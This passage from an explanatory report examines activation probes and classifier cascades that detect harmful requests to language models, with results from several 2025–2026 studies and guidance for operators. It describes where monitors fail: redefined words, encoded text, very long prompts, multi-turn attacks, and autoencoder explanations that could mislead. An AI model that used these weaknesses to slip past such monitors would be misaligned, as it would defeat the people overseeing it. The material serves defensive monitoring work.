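This reduces the effect of a single high score, but the training method still gave most weight to the highest-scoring windows. He and colleagues replaced it with a top-K rule, which scores a training text by the average score of its K highest-scoring windows. They used K = 8, which worked better than 4 or 16.

Suppose, for example, that most tokens score −1. A harmless text contains two technical terms, 14 tokens apart, that score 15 each. A harmful text has no such peaks but contains a 30-token passage in which each token scores 0.8.

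| Pooling rule | Harmless text with two technical terms | Harmful text with a 30-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token | 15 | 0.8 |
| Highest 16-token window | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of the 8 highest windows | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Only two windows contain both technical terms, and each scores (30 − 14)/16 = 1.0. Windows with one term score (15 − 15)/16 = 0, so the average of the top eight is 2/8, or 0.25. The harmless text scores higher under the first two rules, but with top-K pooling, any threshold between 0.25 and 0.8 classifies both texts correctly.

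Top-K pooling can't cancel a single term with a very extreme score, because neighbouring windows overlap. A term that scored 31 would raise all 16 windows containing it to 1.0, and the top-K score would also be 1.0. The pooling probably helps mainly by changing what the probe learns, since training on harmless texts lowers the scores of their eight highest windows together. In use, the monitor replaces top-K pooling with a running average, in which each new window score counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%.

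They also added a penalty for uneven scores:

penalty = Σ p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

where p_t is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the window's score, and μ is the average of the window scores with those weights. The penalty is large when a few high windows stand out from the rest. It applies only to harmless training texts, because a harmful text can contain several separate harmful passages. Applying it to every text generally made the results worse.

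On the biological-weapons data with Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. But He and colleagues report that detection at a 1% false-positive rate improved by 35.55% relative to strong earlier methods. That figure may be in percentage points, as is the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC. The top-K rule accounted for most of the gain in log-space AUROC, which rose from 65.4% to 78.8% with top-K and to 82.2% with the penalty added. For chemical weapons, the same two changes raised it from 78.9% to 81.7%, which is not much more than the variation between training runs.

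#### Where the errors remain

He and colleagues also tested the effect of alarming words directly. They had a language model put 64 terms related to biological weapons into innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors, and kept 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly harmless. Every probe, as well as a language model trained as a classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the main test data, so the problem isn't specific to probes. The new method beat the probe it was based on by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen.

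Most of the probes also flagged requests for tips on a computer game in which the player spreads a disease. These requests are close to rebinding, because their words for infection refer to events in the game. The probes evidently gave too little weight to the context that made those words harmless.

Dense expert conversations also remain a weakness. A long technical discussion can score high in window after window, so requiring several high-scoring windows doesn't help. That requirement could also make a probe miss a redefined everyday word if only a few tokens reflect its dangerous meaning.

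#### Text in a code

He et al. found that probes trained on plain text scored near chance on encoded text when the model could not read the code, but reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885 once the model had learned to read it. They did not retrain the probes, and the encoded text did not contain the harmful words in their usual form, so the improvement must have come from the model's new ability to decode the text. This suggests that a probe's score can depend on what the model understands.

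However, the model learned the code through further training, which changed its weights, unlike a redefinition in a prompt. Decoding also recovers the original dangerous word along with its meaning, so a probe that responded only to the word could also have passed this test once the model's activations represented that word.

### Long prompts and Google's probes

Pooling becomes harder as prompts get longer. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes on short text only, then tested them on prompts that included large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

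A short harmful request has almost no effect on an average over so much text. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1 (invented numbers), the average is −0.9993. An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning how much weight to give each token:

score = Σ e^(a_t) v_t / Σ e^(a_t)

where v_t is the token's score and a_t is its learned importance. But the weights still have to add up to one. If one harmful token has an importance of 6 and all the others have 0, it gets 80% of the weight in a prompt of 100 tokens and about 0.04% in a prompt of 900,000.

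Using only the highest token score avoids this dilution but lets any single token cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the team selected for further work a probe that takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average.

The table compares it with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

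| Error | Average of a linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
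| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The new pooling rule nearly solved the problem of long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe made fewer false alarms than the language model Flash on harmless security questions, so a probe isn't always worse than a language model at telling such questions from real attacks.

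Attacks whose intent emerges over several turns were harder to detect. The probe missed about twice as many of them as Flash did, even though the probe's training data included similar conversations. This is a concern for redefined words because a definition can also come several turns before the word it applies to.

Google's cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It uses the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the prompts in between to Flash, a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide. At the best trade-off, a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

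The design relies on the probe's scores being uncertain when they are wrong. If a redefined word gets a confident but wrong score, the cascade never sends the case to the language model, so neither misses nor false alarms of this kind are corrected. A cascade that instead sends every flagged case to the classifier can still correct a confident false alarm.

### Reading the reply together with the request

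The meaning of a reply can depend on the request. People have redefined words to get past models' refusals, and a monitor that reads the reply without the request has no access to definitions given in the request.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its system for this reason. The earlier version used one classifier for requests and another for replies. The new "exchange classifier" reads each part of the reply together with the conversation so far. Testers trying to get detailed information about weapons found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute, so the team then looked for ways to reduce that.

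In the final version, a linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe has an advantage when the meaning of a reply depends on the request. It reads the activations of the model writing the reply, and attention has already given each reply token access to the whole request. The separate classifier has access to the request only because the system passes it the full exchange. The probe's advantage should help with words the user has redefined, though Cunningham and colleagues did not measure that case separately.

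Training a probe to score unfinished text raises another problem, because two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them becomes harmful. If training gave every token the label of its whole conversation, the probe would learn to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position in proportion to e^(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the 16-token average. Positions with low scores count for little, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a large penalty, but it does get a large penalty for even one confident alarm in a harmless conversation. He and colleagues later replaced this weighting with the top-K rule because it concentrates on so few windows.

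In December 2025, the team ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
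| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The last improvement in security is uncertain because the evidence for it is one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from general traffic, in which few people discuss pathogens or toxic chemicals. On harmless scientific requests, the probe alone raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers, so an operator serving laboratories should expect a higher refusal rate.

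The combination works partly because the probe and the classifier make different errors. Their scores on attempted attacks agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers.

### A probe with its own memory

The most detailed results on changed data come from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The team at Reflection AI built a probe for the company's model Beam to monitor agents, which write and run commands over long sessions. Half of the sessions in their data are longer than about 19,000 tokens.

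The probe reads one layer of Beam, compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and passes the result to a small recurrent network. This network keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates it at every token:

m_t = (1 − g_t) · m_(t−1) + g_t · c_t

where m_t is the memory, c_t is new content computed from the current token, and g_t sets how much of the old memory the new content replaces. Each of the 128 numbers has its own g_t between 0 and 1. If it stays near 0, information from much earlier in the session can survive. A memory like this could in principle record that a word had been redefined, but the team did not test that.

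They also changed the labels, using a language model to divide each session into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and to judge each chunk in light of the text before it. The training set had more than a million labelled chunks. Probes trained on these labels ranked harmful requests much better than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per session. They scored 0.89 to 0.90, compared with 0.60 to 0.65, on a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%. The probes trained on session labels were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

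Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions contained a false alarm. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set. Kimi K3, a large language model that received each chunk with the preceding text, caught 72.7%. A probe with no memory caught 83.3%, so the memory seems to help even though each activation already contains some context.

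The comparison with Kimi gives the probe an advantage, because the probe learned from labels made by the same process as the test labels, while Kimi had only written instructions. On short, isolated security requests, Kimi and two other language models outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates.

#### The same threshold on other data

The threshold produced very different false-alarm rates on different kinds of data.

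| Source of the sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions from the team's own attack generator | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Vendor data from Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Vendor data from Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | (none in the set) | 0.6% |

The Gray Swan false-alarm rate is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 9 points. The other rates still range from 0.6% to 9.6%. The figure for ordinary coding is reassuring for most programmers, but it is weak evidence about false alarms for people whose legitimate work involves attack tools.

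Training data had a large effect. A probe trained only on the synthetic sessions scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor data, measured by the same restricted AUROC. A probe trained on a similar number of chunks from all the sources scored 0.836.

The probe also flagged more harmless-labelled chunks when the session contained harm elsewhere. At the 5% setting, it flagged 21.0% of these chunks, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions. The harmful content may have raised the probe's scores on these chunks. But when the researchers read them, many looked harmful, so some of the apparent errors were probably mistakes in the labels.

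### Tools that turn activations into text

A score can't tell an operator what the model takes a word to mean, and a written description of the activation might. A natural language autoencoder produces such descriptions with two models. One writes an English explanation of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation. Training minimises

1 − cos(reconstructed activation, original activation)

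so the pair does well if the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee that the explanation is true in ordinary English. Suppose the first model always writes "music" when the activation represents weapons, and the second model reverses the substitution. The reconstruction would be as good as if the first model had written "weapons", but the explanation would mislead a person reading it.

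Denamganaï tested the explanations on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a generator wrote a true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. Another language model then ranked the accounts using different evidence. Its score is a gain,

gain = (result − baseline) / (perfect result − baseline)

where the baseline is the result with evidence from the wrong conversations. A gain of 0% means that the evidence didn't help, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

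| Evidence given to the language model | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder explanation, Gemma | about 25% |
| Answer from an Activation Oracle | 19% |
| Autoencoder explanation, Qwen | 12% |
| Logit lens | at most 7% |

The Activation Oracle is the kind of question-answering model mentioned earlier. The logit lens lists the words that an activation would predict if it came from the last layer. All of these tools lost most of the details. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. An explanation could therefore reveal a conversation's topic and still be wrong about what a word stood for.

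If the text states a definition, it makes more sense to read it there. The tools would be more valuable for finding something the text doesn't reveal. Denamganaï tried one such case, asking whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Denamganaï's results support that caution, though they come from smaller models.

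### What operators can do, and what it costs

An operator can start by setting the threshold on harmless text from its own users. This requires labelled examples from each main group of users, especially groups that use alarming words in their work. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the probe miss more harmful text. When Alfano and colleagues lowered the permitted false alarm rate from 5% to 1% of harmless sessions, their probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks, down from 93.1%.

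The operator also has to repeat this work when the model changes. Tsatsos found that fixed thresholds flagged more harmless prompts after distillation, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about the same problem. Setting a new threshold requires fresh labelled data but not necessarily a new probe.

Running a probe takes little compute, but it can slow the model. Alfano and colleagues measured its effect on Beam with 64 simultaneous users, releasing text only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the operator had to pay for that processor.

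A second classifier is the most practical way to correct false alarms on redefined words, provided that it receives the definition along with the flagged passage. In Wu and Xiao's tests on invented vocabularies, supplying the definition corrected most of the errors on redefined words. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more redefined everyday words, but if that raised the share of traffic sent to the classifier from 5.5% to 11%, the classifier would need roughly twice as much compute.

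An operator with computation to spare can add a question to the text before the probe reads the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this "prompted probing" because it needs little training data and works well on new data. The method is promising for redefined words because a question about what the user is asking for could make the model apply a definition it would otherwise not use. The model has to process the added question each time, so an operator might use the method only for cases that score near the threshold. It would then miss redefined words that score far below the threshold.

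Better training examples reduce the need for these corrections, but matched examples take careful human work. An operator without enough staff time to build a large training set can at least build a test set. With 100 pairs of words and one text for each of the four combinations of word and meaning, the set has 400 texts. If a person needs three minutes to check each text and the model's answer to a question about it, checking the whole set takes 20 hours.
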